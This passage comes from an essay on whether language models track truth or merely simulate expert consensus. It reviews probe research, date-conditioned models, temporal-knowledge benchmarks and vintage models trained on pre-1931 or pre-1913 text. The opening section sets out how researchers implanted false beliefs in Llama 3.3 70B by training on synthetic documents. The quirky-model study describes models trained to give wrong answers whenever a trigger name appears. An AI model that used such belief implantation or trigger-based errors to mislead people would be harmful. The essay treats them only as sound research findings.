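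This worry has experimental support. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims. Some were subtle, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, and others were blatant, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tested whether the model used each claim in related tasks, whether it kept asserting the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for genuine knowledge.

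Even with the most persuasive prompts, the model applied a false claim in a task but often abandoned it in a debate, and its activations for the claim still differed from those for facts it had learned. This agrees with the results for historical personas.

Training on synthetic documents worked much better. The researchers generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts in which the claim was true, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages. The resulting beliefs often survived debate, and the model's internal activity for them resembled its activity for genuine knowledge. The tests must have detected what the model had absorbed from its texts rather than truth, since the claims were still false. A mistaken medical consensus would contribute roughly the same thing to a model's training, thousands of documents that agree with one another.

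The exceptions were implanted claims that blatantly contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The model didn't maintain these under scrutiny, and the researchers could still distinguish them from genuine knowledge inside the model. A model might therefore detect a mistaken consensus if it conflicted with enough else in the training texts. But the blatant claims also contradicted what nearly every expert believes, so the result doesn't show that a model can detect an error experts share.

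### A probe without labels

If the labels are the problem, researchers could try to find a truth direction without them. One method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the idea that a statement and its denial can't both be true. It uses pairs of texts, x⁺ and x⁻, that give opposite answers to the same question, and trains a probe p to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

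Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this penalty doesn't single out knowledge. Let h be any feature of the questions that is always 0 or 1. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term is [h − h]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0. The features "physicians in 1840 would have said yes" and "today's experts would say yes" therefore both have zero penalty, whatever the true answers are.

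The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also tested which ones the method finds. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. In one version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert everyone agrees with, and added a random opinion from Alice about each review. This created a small example of a consensus unrelated to the truth. The method found probes that predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting whether the reviews were positive or negative.

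Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation, that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer. Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating her opinion. In it, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes predicted these wrong answers, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the correct answers.

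One response would be to list all the truth-like features in a model and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would work, because a model that predicts internet text could use features for the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. If so, one of those features would surely be for the beliefs of today's medical profession.

### Errors that only Bob makes

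Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found that probes can recover correct answers from a model that has learned to give wrong ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. For addition, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

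A probe's score is how often it ranks a true item above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions harder than those used to train the probes, following Bob's errors gave an average score of 0.53, and a probe with the correct labels in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best transferred probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. Without the restriction to harder questions, the best method recovered 89% of the equivalent gap.

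These results show that a model can keep one answer available while a character gives another, much as Llama did in the role of Darwin. They are also useful because anyone can check the arithmetic without asking an expert. But everybody already accepts the correct sums, so the experiment only separates truth from one character's mistakes. The past-expert test needs a way to separate truth from a mistake that nearly all experts share.

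Label-free probes did worse when trained on more data. When Mallen and colleagues trained contrast-consistent search on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the difference on the harder questions, compared with 15% when they trained it on all the examples. The extra examples included Bob's errors, which may have given the method other consistent patterns to find.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

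When a model answering as a past expert blames childbed fever on vitiated fluids but a probe scores that statement as false, the model might seem to be hiding what it knows. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and answers in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, without assigning any roles. Probes were more accurate than direct answers, sometimes by a lot. On one set of factual claims, a probe on GPT-J was right 71.0% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 50.4% of the time.

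However, most of the disagreements arose because the probe or the model was unsure. The probe and the model also did better on different questions, and combining them improved accuracy in four of six cases. Only one of the three data sets had many cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and even there the probe made many errors. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The results for historical personas are stronger because they average over many statements and compare each role with the same model's ordinary state.

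Early probes could also fail badly after simple changes of wording. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests on LLaMA 30b, probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly. On statements with "not" added, their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some negated ones to the training data raised that accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

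Researchers have since largely fixed this fault. *Social Priors* (2026) trained its probe on both plain and negated statements, and the probe separated true from false perfectly within each group. The same probe, trained once on the original Qwen3-32B, still worked well on new statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that consistent truth directions appear in capable models but not in weaker ones, which may explain some of the early failures.

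Better accuracy doesn't solve the problem of labels, though. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* cautions that such probes may not measure truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a probe with only two classes has to classify a contested claim as true or false, often with high confidence. A probe would be most useful on claims that today's experts get wrong, but many of those may well be contested, so it could be least reliable on them.

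### Does predicting text reward truth?

A language model may still be able to track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that doing so may help it predict the next word, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies. They are replying to critics who argue that a program trained only to predict words has no use for the difference between true and false. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely a question for experiments.

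Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed one way this could happen. They trained a very small model on texts in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned a direction that separated true statements from false ones, because the accuracy of a text so far helped predict the rest.

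However, the same mechanism could produce a direction for any set of opinions that tend to appear together. An 1840 treatise that blamed childbed fever on inflammation would probably also recommend early and heavy bleeding. A model trained on such treatises could lower its penalty by inferring the author's camp, whether or not either camp was right.

A more sceptical view is that a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, contains only simulations of people. The closest thing it has to knowledge would then be a summary of what people in general think, which it adjusts to suit a particular speaker. This fits one of Mallen and colleagues' findings quite well. Probes in the middle layers tended to find the correct answer whoever was speaking, while probes in later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. The correct answers in the middle layers could reflect either knowledge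 or pooled opinion. The argument is weaker for chat models such as the Llama that played Darwin, because developers have trained them further to give answers that score well.

The sceptical view also has trouble explaining how models handle stories. If a girl expects to find biscuits in a tin that her father has secretly emptied, a good model will predict that she finds none. It has to represent the state of the tin separately from her belief about it. But what her father did is in the story, so the model doesn't need to discover anything the author left out.

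Medical texts sometimes contain evidence that the author didn't understand. Deaths in a maternity ward depended on what was on the doctors' hands, whatever the doctors believed. Training on a table of cases like Gordon's therefore rewards a model for working out how the disease spreads, because that would help it predict which women fell ill, while training on a treatise rewards it for working out what the author believed. Training texts contain both, but medical authors have probably written far more pages of opinion about childbed fever than of case tables.

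## What do date-conditioned models and tests of dated knowledge measure?

A model prompted to answer as an expert from 1840 has to pick out which of the things it learned in training belong to that year. Developers can make this easier by attaching a date to every training text, and researchers have built tests of whether models can identify what was true in a given year. But answers can change over time either because the world changed or because people changed their minds about something that stayed the same.

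### Valid time and transaction time

Database designers distinguish a fact's valid time from its transaction time. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines valid time as "the time when the fact is true in the modeled reality". Transaction time is the period during which the database holds the fact as current. If an employee moves house in January and the company records the new address in March, the address has a valid time starting in January and a transaction time starting in March.

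For a historical question, we can treat the accepted opinion of the day as the database. We will consider some answers people have given to two questions, "Who is the president of the United States?" and "What causes childbed fever?"

| Answer | Valid time: when it was true | Transaction time: when it was accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Van Buren is president | March 1837 to March 1841 | Almost exactly the same dates |
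| Bacteria cause childbed fever | As long as the disease has existed | From about 1880 |
| Foul air causes childbed fever | Never | In 1840 and for decades afterwards, among many physicians |

The words "in 1840" are therefore ambiguous in the question "What caused childbed fever in 1840?" The right answer is "bacteria" if the date is a valid time, and "foul air" or another theory of the period if it is a transaction time. The question "Who was president in 1840?" has the same answer either way. A test made up of questions like the one about the president can't show which kind of date a model is responding to, and the factual questions on which prompted cutoffs worked best were of this kind.

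We can write A(q, v) for the true answer to question q about time v, and C(q, v, t) for the answer about time v that people accepted at date t. If the question is who the president is, A changes with v and C follows it closely. If the question is what causes childbed fever, A is the same for every v, and only C changes as t moves from 1840 to the present. A truth-tracker's own answers follow A. The past-expert test compares C(q, 1840, 1840) with C(q, now, now), so A affects the result only where today's experts are right.

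### Putting a date on each text

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, introduced a simple form of date-conditioning that later researchers have built on. They wanted to fix a problem with facts that change. Some news articles report that the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and others that he plays for the Lakers, so a model trained without dates may end up with little confidence in either team. Their method works like this:

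1. They take a sentence from a dated news article and hide a name or a date in it.
2. They put the year of publication in front of the sentence, as in "year: 2014".
3. They train the model to fill the gap. The penalty is −log P(y | x, t), where y is the hidden text, x is the rest of the sentence and t is the year.
4. When they question the trained model, they put the year they are interested in before the question.

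They applied this to T5, a Google model, using articles from 2010 to 2018. For comparison, they trained one model on the same articles without dates and nine separate models on one year each.

To test the models, the researchers built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The correct way to complete "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its words overlapped with those of a correct answer. For 2010 to 2018, the model without dates scored 28.1, the nine separate models 28.5 and the date-conditioned model 29.6. The gain is small, but the date can correct individual answers. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, the model without dates answered Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the date-conditioned model correctly answered David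 Cameron.

For 2019 and 2020, which the training articles didn't cover, the date-conditioned model again beat the one without dates, by 22.2 to 19.8. However, none of the models predicted an answer that had changed after 2018. The date only helped the model carry forward answers that were still correct.

Dhingra and colleagues define a date as either the time when someone wrote a statement or a time when it holds. Their training articles carry publication dates, while their test uses Wikidata's record of when each fact was true. This works reasonably well because news is mostly about the present, but they warn that an article's date need not match the dates of the events in it. The difference is clear in medical writing. A model trained on a treatise labelled "year: 1840" learns what the writer believed about childbed fever, and it can learn about the same beliefs from Hallett's survey of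 such treatises, labelled "year: 2005".

### Evans's compartmentalized model

The AI researcher Owain Evans proposed a much larger version of the idea in *Vintage Large Language Models*. His "compartmentalized" model would be trained on all available text up to 2024, with every document clearly dated. A user could then specify a date and, if the training worked, get an answer without anachronisms. The model could learn to read and reason from modern text, which is far more plentiful than surviving nineteenth-century text.

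Evans warns that this would not be a true vintage model, because later information might contaminate its answers. The talk therefore presents it as a complement to vintage models, which could pass some of their work to it.

### A temporal language model from 2026

In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) describe TLM-1, a date-conditioned model from Calcifer Computing. They started with Ettin, a model with 400 million weights, and trained it further on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. Every text began with a special token for its year. During training they hid short stretches of text for the model to fill in, and 90% of the time they also hid the year, so the model learned to date documents too. The trained model filled in missing text correctly 54% of the time and named the right year 70% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing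 the year at random.

TLM-1 also learned the order of the years without any instruction. All 30 of its year tokens started with the same numerical representation. After training, the representations lay along a curve in almost perfect calendar order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

But when the researchers asked it directly to complete "President ___ made a speech today", it filled in "Obama" for every year, including the 1990s. They suspect an imbalance in the training texts or a preference left over from Ettin, which had learned from undated text. Bayes' rule shows how such a preference can overwhelm the date:

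P(F | C, T) = [P(T | F, C) / P(T | C)] × P(F | C)

Here F is the word that fills the gap, C is the rest of the sentence and T is the year. P(F | C) is the probability the model gives the word when it ignores the year, and the fraction in brackets is the factor by which the year changes that probability. Suppose only two names are possible, and the model gives Obama a probability of 0.95 and Clinton 0.05 when it ignores the year. If the year 1995 multiplies Clinton's probability by 4 and Obama's by 0.84, Clinton rises to 0.20 but Obama only falls to about 0.80, so the model still answers "Obama".

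Duderstadt and Helm's solution is to replace P(F | C) with equal probabilities for a short list of plausible words. In the illustration, this gives Clinton a probability of about 0.83. When the list was TLM-1's four most probable names, the corrected probabilities matched each president's time in office.

The same correction would be less informative about childbed fever, because the fraction in brackets depends on how well the model can date a sentence from its wording. A sentence that contains "streptococcus" clearly dates from after 1840, so a corrected model would give it a low probability for that year. That probability would accurately reflect what people wrote, but it would not be evidence about the disease.

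Duderstadt and Helm caution that their results depend on the texts they used, yet they sometimes treat a change in wording as evidence of a change in the world. The probability of "young" in the sentence "The United States is a ___ country" fell sharply between 1990 and 2019, which they take to reflect an ageing population. But people usually call a country young because it was founded recently, so the change may have had little to do with the population's age.

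### How later texts affect earlier answers

Dhingra and colleagues' nine separate models each had their own weights, so training one of them on articles from 2018 couldn't alter the answers of the model for 2010. In a date-conditioned model, all the years share one set of weights, and the date is only a few more tokens of context. Every training step on a text from 2018 adjusts the same numbers that the model uses to answer for 2010. (Even the nine separate models weren't free of later information, because all of them started from a version of T5 that had learned from web pages collected in April 2019.)

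The training penalty discourages leakage only where texts from the earlier date give a different answer from later ones. If a thousand passages from 1840 blame inflammation or foul air, the model will learn to do the same when given that year. For a question that none of its 1840 texts answer, it has to extrapolate, and it can draw on texts from any date. Leakage is therefore most likely on the questions where a tester hopes to find insight.

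Date labels help a model keep facts from different years separate, to some extent. When Dhingra and colleagues continued training with articles from 2019, the model without dates got worse at answering questions about earlier years. The date-conditioned model barely got worse, even when 60% of the additional training text came from 2019. But those tests covered facts that the news stated plainly at the time, so they don't show how a model would fill a gap in the record.

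If developers solved the leakage problem completely and had unlimited dated texts and perfect training, P(y | x, t) would equal the proportion of texts from year t that complete the passage x with y. For 1840, the model would divide its probability between the theories of the period, and for 2026 it would assign nearly all its probability to bacteria. Such a model would be very useful to historians because it would preserve disagreements that a chatbot tends to understate. It would also accurately record belief by date, which is C(q, t, t) in the notation above.

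Where today's experts are wrong, a date-conditioned model would repeat their error for 2026 and give an older opinion for 1840. A user can't get the truth instead by entering a different year, and even a future year doesn't help much. When Dhingra and colleagues asked their model about years up to 2029, its confidence fell fastest for answers that had changed before. The model had learned which kinds of fact tend to change, but correcting an expert error would also require the new answer.

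### Tests that take their answers from a database

Most tests of dated knowledge compare a model's answers with a database. *ChroKnowledge* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on three subjects where answers can change. General facts, such as which team an athlete played for, came from Wikidata and covered 2010 to 2023. Medical facts came from the Unified Medical Language System, a database of biomedical terms updated yearly, and covered 2020 to 2024. Legal facts came from the US Code of Federal Regulations and covered 2010 to 2023. For each subject, about half of the items changed during the period and half stayed the same.

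The correct answer for a given year is whatever the database lists. To count as fully correct, a model had to give a listed answer all five times it was asked, each time after seeing a different set of examples. Models generally did worse on recent years, which fewer of their training texts covered. Their scores varied less from year to year in medicine than on general facts.

When a database has no entry for a year, the researchers fill the gap with the previous answer. In their example, the database lists Ronaldo at Manchester United in 2009 and Real Madrid in 2018, so they would fill in Manchester United for the years between. But Ronaldo moved to Real Madrid in 2009, and TempLAMA correctly gives that club for 2012. If the database really had this gap, a model that answered "Real Madrid" for the years 2010 to 2017 would be marked wrong each time.

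The general and medical questions also use different kinds of date. The researchers took the general facts from one copy of Wikidata, so the answer for 2012 is what the database now holds about 2012, or C(q, 2012, now). The medical answers come from successive yearly editions, which makes them closer to C(q, 2020, 2020). These answers may change because experts revised an entry, even if the disease itself did not change. *Chronologic* goes further in this direction and takes its answers from people writing at the time. A simulator of the people who maintain these databases could get full marks on all of ChroKnowledge, while a truth-tracker would lose a mark wherever the maintainers had made a mistake.

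Park and colleagues also tried to improve the answers by showing a model what it had said about neighbouring years. For items whose answer stayed the same, this raised the share that the models got right for every year by an average of 11.5% in medicine, but by only 2.8% for general facts. When the answer had changed, the method was 10% to 30% as effective, presumably because the answer for a neighbouring year was often wrong.

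A model can do well on dated questions without using the date. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) took questions that six models had answered correctly and removed the year. The models still answered between 51% and 60% of them correctly. For example, a model asked what prize Hemingway won in 1954 will probably answer the Nobel Prize with or without the year. A model can also ignore a date that matters. The small model Mistral 7B correctly named Nawaz Sharif as Pakistan's prime minister in 1992, but also named him for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

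### Temporal heads

If a model does use the date, researchers can look for the parts that process it. Attention heads are small components of a model that carry information from one word in a text to another. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) searched three models for heads that mattered for dated facts but not for timeless ones. They found two such "temporal heads" in Llama 2 and one each in Qwen 1.5 and Phi-3-mini. They then set these heads' output to zero and tested the models again. The first two columns give the average score on the correct answer, in per cent, and the third gives the score on a general quiz.

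| Model | Dated facts | Timeless facts | General quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Without the heads, the models often named the president of a different year. The heads also responded, though more weakly, to indirect dates such as "the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". In one test, the researchers copied a head's activity from a prompt that Llama 2 answered correctly into one it got wrong, and the model's answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president at the time.

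This is good evidence that particular components help a model match a fact to a year. Other parts of the model must also contribute, because the models kept most of their score on dated facts without these components.

Park and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the team, president, chief executive or other item that Wikidata lists for the year. Their timeless facts included the colours of fruit and the number of sides of a triangle. Neither set includes facts like the cause of childbed fever, which stayed the same while opinion about it changed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the attention heads respond to the date when something was true or to the date when people believed it. A simulator of well-informed present-day people would answer both sets correctly.

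### Claims from papers the model hasn't seen

*ScienceMeter* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to the past-expert test because it uses scientific claims, some of which date from after the model's training. It covers 15,444 papers from ten fields, in groups of three on related subjects. In each group, the first paper came out before the model's knowledge cutoff, the second came out after it, and the third was more recent still and stood for future knowledge. For each paper, a language model wrote one claim that the paper supports and one related claim that it does not, which gave 30,888 claims in all.

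They then taught two open models about the second paper in each group, either by further training or by including its abstract in the prompt. With the best methods, the models still got 85.9% of the older claims right and learned 71.7% of the new claims they had been unsure about. They also became confident and correct about 37.7% of the future claims they had been unsure about, which the researchers call projection.

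On all three measures, a claim counts as correct if the paper supports it. If a paper reports a result that later turns out to be wrong, a model still has to accept the claim to get the mark. A simulator of the scientific literature could score 100% on both the older and the new papers and still be wrong wherever the literature was wrong.

Projection is harder to dismiss, because the model has to answer before it has seen the paper. But the task is to predict what researchers will publish, and a good simulator of a research community would do that well. Most new papers extend earlier work rather than overturn it. In one of the researchers' examples, the older paper covers the basic features of microglia (immune cells in the brain), the new one covers molecules they produce, and the future one covers their role in Alzheimer's disease. A model could predict the third from the direction of the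 first two without disagreeing with anyone.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some projections they marked wrong may turn out to be correct. A model that contradicted a mistaken consensus years before the experts did would get no credit unless one of the collected papers supported its answer.

### Telling a fact from a belief

The KaBLE benchmark ("Knowledge and Belief Evaluation") seems from its description to address the difference between truth and belief directly. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) first used it on 15 models in *Belief in the Machine*, and a later version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* describes the study as a test of whether AI systems can "separate truth from what people believe to be true".

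Some questions ask a model whether a statement is true. Others state what somebody believes and then ask about that belief. James Zou, who led the study, gives the example of a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains and asks the model what fraction the user believes people use. The correct answer is 10%, because the question is about the user's belief. Models often replied instead that the figure is a myth.

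Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs.

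The newer models can evidently distinguish a belief from a fact, since Mary's false beliefs are no easier to tell from facts than the user's. They seem to fail with the user's beliefs because they correct the user instead of answering the question. Developers may have encouraged this by trying to stop chatbots from agreeing with misinformation.

When a model corrects the myth about the brain, it agrees with neuroscientists and disagrees with one user. A simulator of neuroscientists would do the same, so the correction doesn't show that these models give truth more weight than belief. That simulator could get full marks on the whole test by judging the statements according to what experts accept and using the prompt to report what the user or Mary believes.

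## What changes when a model is trained only on old texts?

A vintage model avoids the main weakness of a date-conditioned model because it is never trained on later texts. Suppose developers trained one only on texts from before 1840. A tester could ask it about childbed fever without giving it a role or a pretended date, and the model couldn't recall the answer from Semmelweis, Pasteur or a modern textbook. In the leakage formula p = (1 − w)h + wc, the pull w towards the later consensus would be 0, so the model would give h, its own reading of the older texts.

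Modern models are hard to test because nobody can yet list the errors of today's experts. Training only on old texts also avoids this problem. A vintage model from 1840 would have learned from the physicians of 1840, and we know many of their errors.

### Evans's proposal

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans, who named these models "vintage", proposed using them to test forecasting and invention. A model trained only on texts up to 2019 could predict the course of the pandemic as evidence accumulated, and one trained only on texts up to 1989 could try to reinvent the web. Researchers could then compare the results with what actually happened.

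The main obstacle is a shortage of text. Evans estimates that a strong model might need 50 trillion words, far more than survives from any early period. People also never wrote down a lot of their practical knowledge. One remedy is to train a weak model on clean text from, say, 1900, have it paraphrase the surviving documents, and train a better model on the paraphrases. That might help a model learn the language of the period, but it can't supply evidence that nobody recorded.

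### Talkie

The best-known vintage model is talkie. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Even if every token were a whole word, the training text would be about half of one per cent of Evans's figure.

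Software had to transcribe all of this text from scanned pages, a process that garbles many words. With the same amount of computation, models trained on such transcripts reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it relies on modern AI models and has sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts.

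To find out what the old text changes, Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy but worse on general knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that made no sense in 1930, the gap roughly halved. They suspect that bad transcription and a different mix of subjects explain some of what remains. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff, so if the twin answers a scientific question better, it may be because it learned from cleaner text.

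Levine and colleagues then measured how surprising later history is to talkie, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. A description's surprise score is higher when the model assigns it a lower probability. The scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, that summer. In mid-September their project page still listed the release as planned, and the model does not seem to have appeared by early December.

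### Models that stop at 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did more to prevent leakage. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries. The researchers removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits. They also built the model's list of tokens from the old texts to keep out modern words.

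Chat training was harder, because the example answers normally come from people today or from modern models. Luo and colleagues allowed an answer to contain only words found in a source passage from before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Any numbers had to come from the passage too, and a program discarded answers that broke the rule. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained a version of TypewriterLM to write questions, which produced another 287,860 question-answer pairs.

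They tested the result on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia. Their surprise score is

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over the tokens) / (length in bytes)

where a byte is roughly one letter. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, and talkie averaged 1.14 and 1.61. For a description of 50 letters, talkie's difference comes to about 23 bits, which makes the later event roughly ten million times less probable. But an average can hide a few leaked facts, so the researchers also asked the models to explain each event and say when it happened.

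They used 1,744 of the events for this and included three smaller vintage models with cutoffs between 1875 and 1900. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the lenient one required only the detail. The table gives the percentage of events that each model's chat version got right.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, lenient |
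|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The 0.9% in the last column is only about nine events, which suggests little leakage. But TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score for later events is very weak evidence, because the model could recall almost nothing from before its cutoff either. A weak model may have learned from leaked texts but be unable to reproduce them.

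A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights each. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on similar models for Polish, the team trained them on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A tester could ask two of the models the same question and learn whether the texts from the years between their cutoffs changed the answer.

A forum discussion, *History LLMs*, quotes the Ranke project as claiming that models trained only on old texts "don't roleplay; they embody their training data". This fairly describes their advantage over a persona prompt, but it would also describe a belief-simulator.

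### How later knowledge still gets in

When Levine and colleagues asked an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some New Deal laws. It got a few of the dates wrong, but no text from 1930 could have supplied the answer. The released version still contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

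Some modern documents get into the training data because their recorded dates are wrong. Others are new editions of old books, with an introduction or footnotes by a later editor. A modern edition of Gordon's treatise would be about the worst case for a test on childbed fever, because the editor would probably explain that Gordon was right.

Luo and colleagues traced leaks in TypewriterLM to the way libraries date a series. The catalogue may give only the year the series began, so volumes published much later passed the filter. TypewriterLM generated the claim that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from later volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. An early version of the model also generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Medical journals could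 cause the same problem, since *The Lancet* was already being published in 1840 and still is today.

If a model trained only on old texts mentions a later event, a tester can spot the leak from the event's date. Changes of opinion are harder to catch because they have no clear date. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could leak into a model without showing up in their tests, and later attitudes to handwashing presumably could too.

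Chat training can also bring modern influence into the model. Levine and colleagues started talkie's chat training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its replies and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The team accepts that this also made its behaviour less true to the period, and the smaller version ended up writing in listicles. A judge trained on modern medical texts might also give slightly higher marks to answers that agree with modern medicine. A tester can avoid this by using the base version, which has had no chat training, though it's harder to question.

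Yakura and colleagues include prompts among the ways later information enters a vintage system. For example, if a tester asks whether doctors carry childbed fever on their hands, the question introduces an idea that most British treatises of the time barely discussed.

Evans thinks some leakage would remain even if every text had the right date, because "what we store is a function of what we care about". Suppose 5% of the pages printed about childbed fever before 1840 argued for contagion, and later librarians kept those pages twice as often as the rest because they had turned out to matter. Those pages would then make up 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or 9.5%, of the surviving pages. The correct view would be almost twice as common in a model's training data as it had been in print, even though no page mentioned anything from after 1840.

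### Does a vintage model have a view of its own?

A model can track the truth only if it has answers of its own, and the historian Benjamin Breen doubts that talkie represents any one place or time. In Res Obscura, Breen calls it a "free-floating index" of ideas from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Small cues in a prompt can change which decade its output resembles. When Breen capitalized "Discoveries" in a request for a poem, talkie produced something like Tennyson, while a more modern request produced verse closer to that of the 1920s.

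The chat version also differs from the base version. Breen suggests that the base model contains plenty of knowledge about the 1920s, but that the etiquette manuals made the chat version sound more like a late Victorian. When Breen asked 70 copies about their age, profession and home, most answered as men, a surprising number said they lived in London, and some said they were physicians.

In a later experiment, described in *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen asked the model "Who are you?" while turning single neurons, the small units inside a model, up or down. The replies included an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. Breen cautions that a surprising reply is "not confirmation of a stable identity". Strong changes of this kind can also push a model into states that never occur in normal use, so the experiment is weak evidence of how talkie normally behaves. But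 historical people and professions are normal answers for talkie even without these changes.

If talkie were asked about a disputed disease, its answer might depend on which decade the wording suggested. A model that tracks the truth should name the same cause regardless of the wording, because the cause itself didn't change. But old-fashioned wording may unintentionally prompt a model to adopt a persona, so a different answer wouldn't necessarily mean the model had abandoned its own view. A tester would have to word the question in many different ways before treating any answer as the model's own.

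### Gordon's treatise in a clean model

None of these models can be used to settle the question of childbed fever, because Talkie, TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B all stop well after Pasteur found the streptococcus. Even a model that stops at 1875 could have learned the answer from Holmes and Semmelweis. Beri-beri, once blamed on a fungus, would be a better test for a model that stops at 1913. But suppose somebody built a model with one settled view, trained on no text from after 1840, and it replied that doctors and midwives carry childbed fever from patient to patient.

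Leakage couldn't explain the reply, but the model could still have recalled the right answer from Gordon or a later supporter of contagion such as Denman. Gordon's treatise of 1795 falls within the dates of Luo and colleagues' collection, which begins in 1700, and it would also fall within those of a collection that ended in 1840.

This weakens the evidence. In the earlier example, where a truth-tracker gave the true answer 70% of the time and a simulator 5%, one correct answer raised the probability that the model was a truth-tracker from 0.50 to 0.93. But if 30% of the old texts supported contagion, a simulator that reproduced the divided profession would give the correct answer 30% of the time. The same answer would raise the probability only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30), or 0.70.

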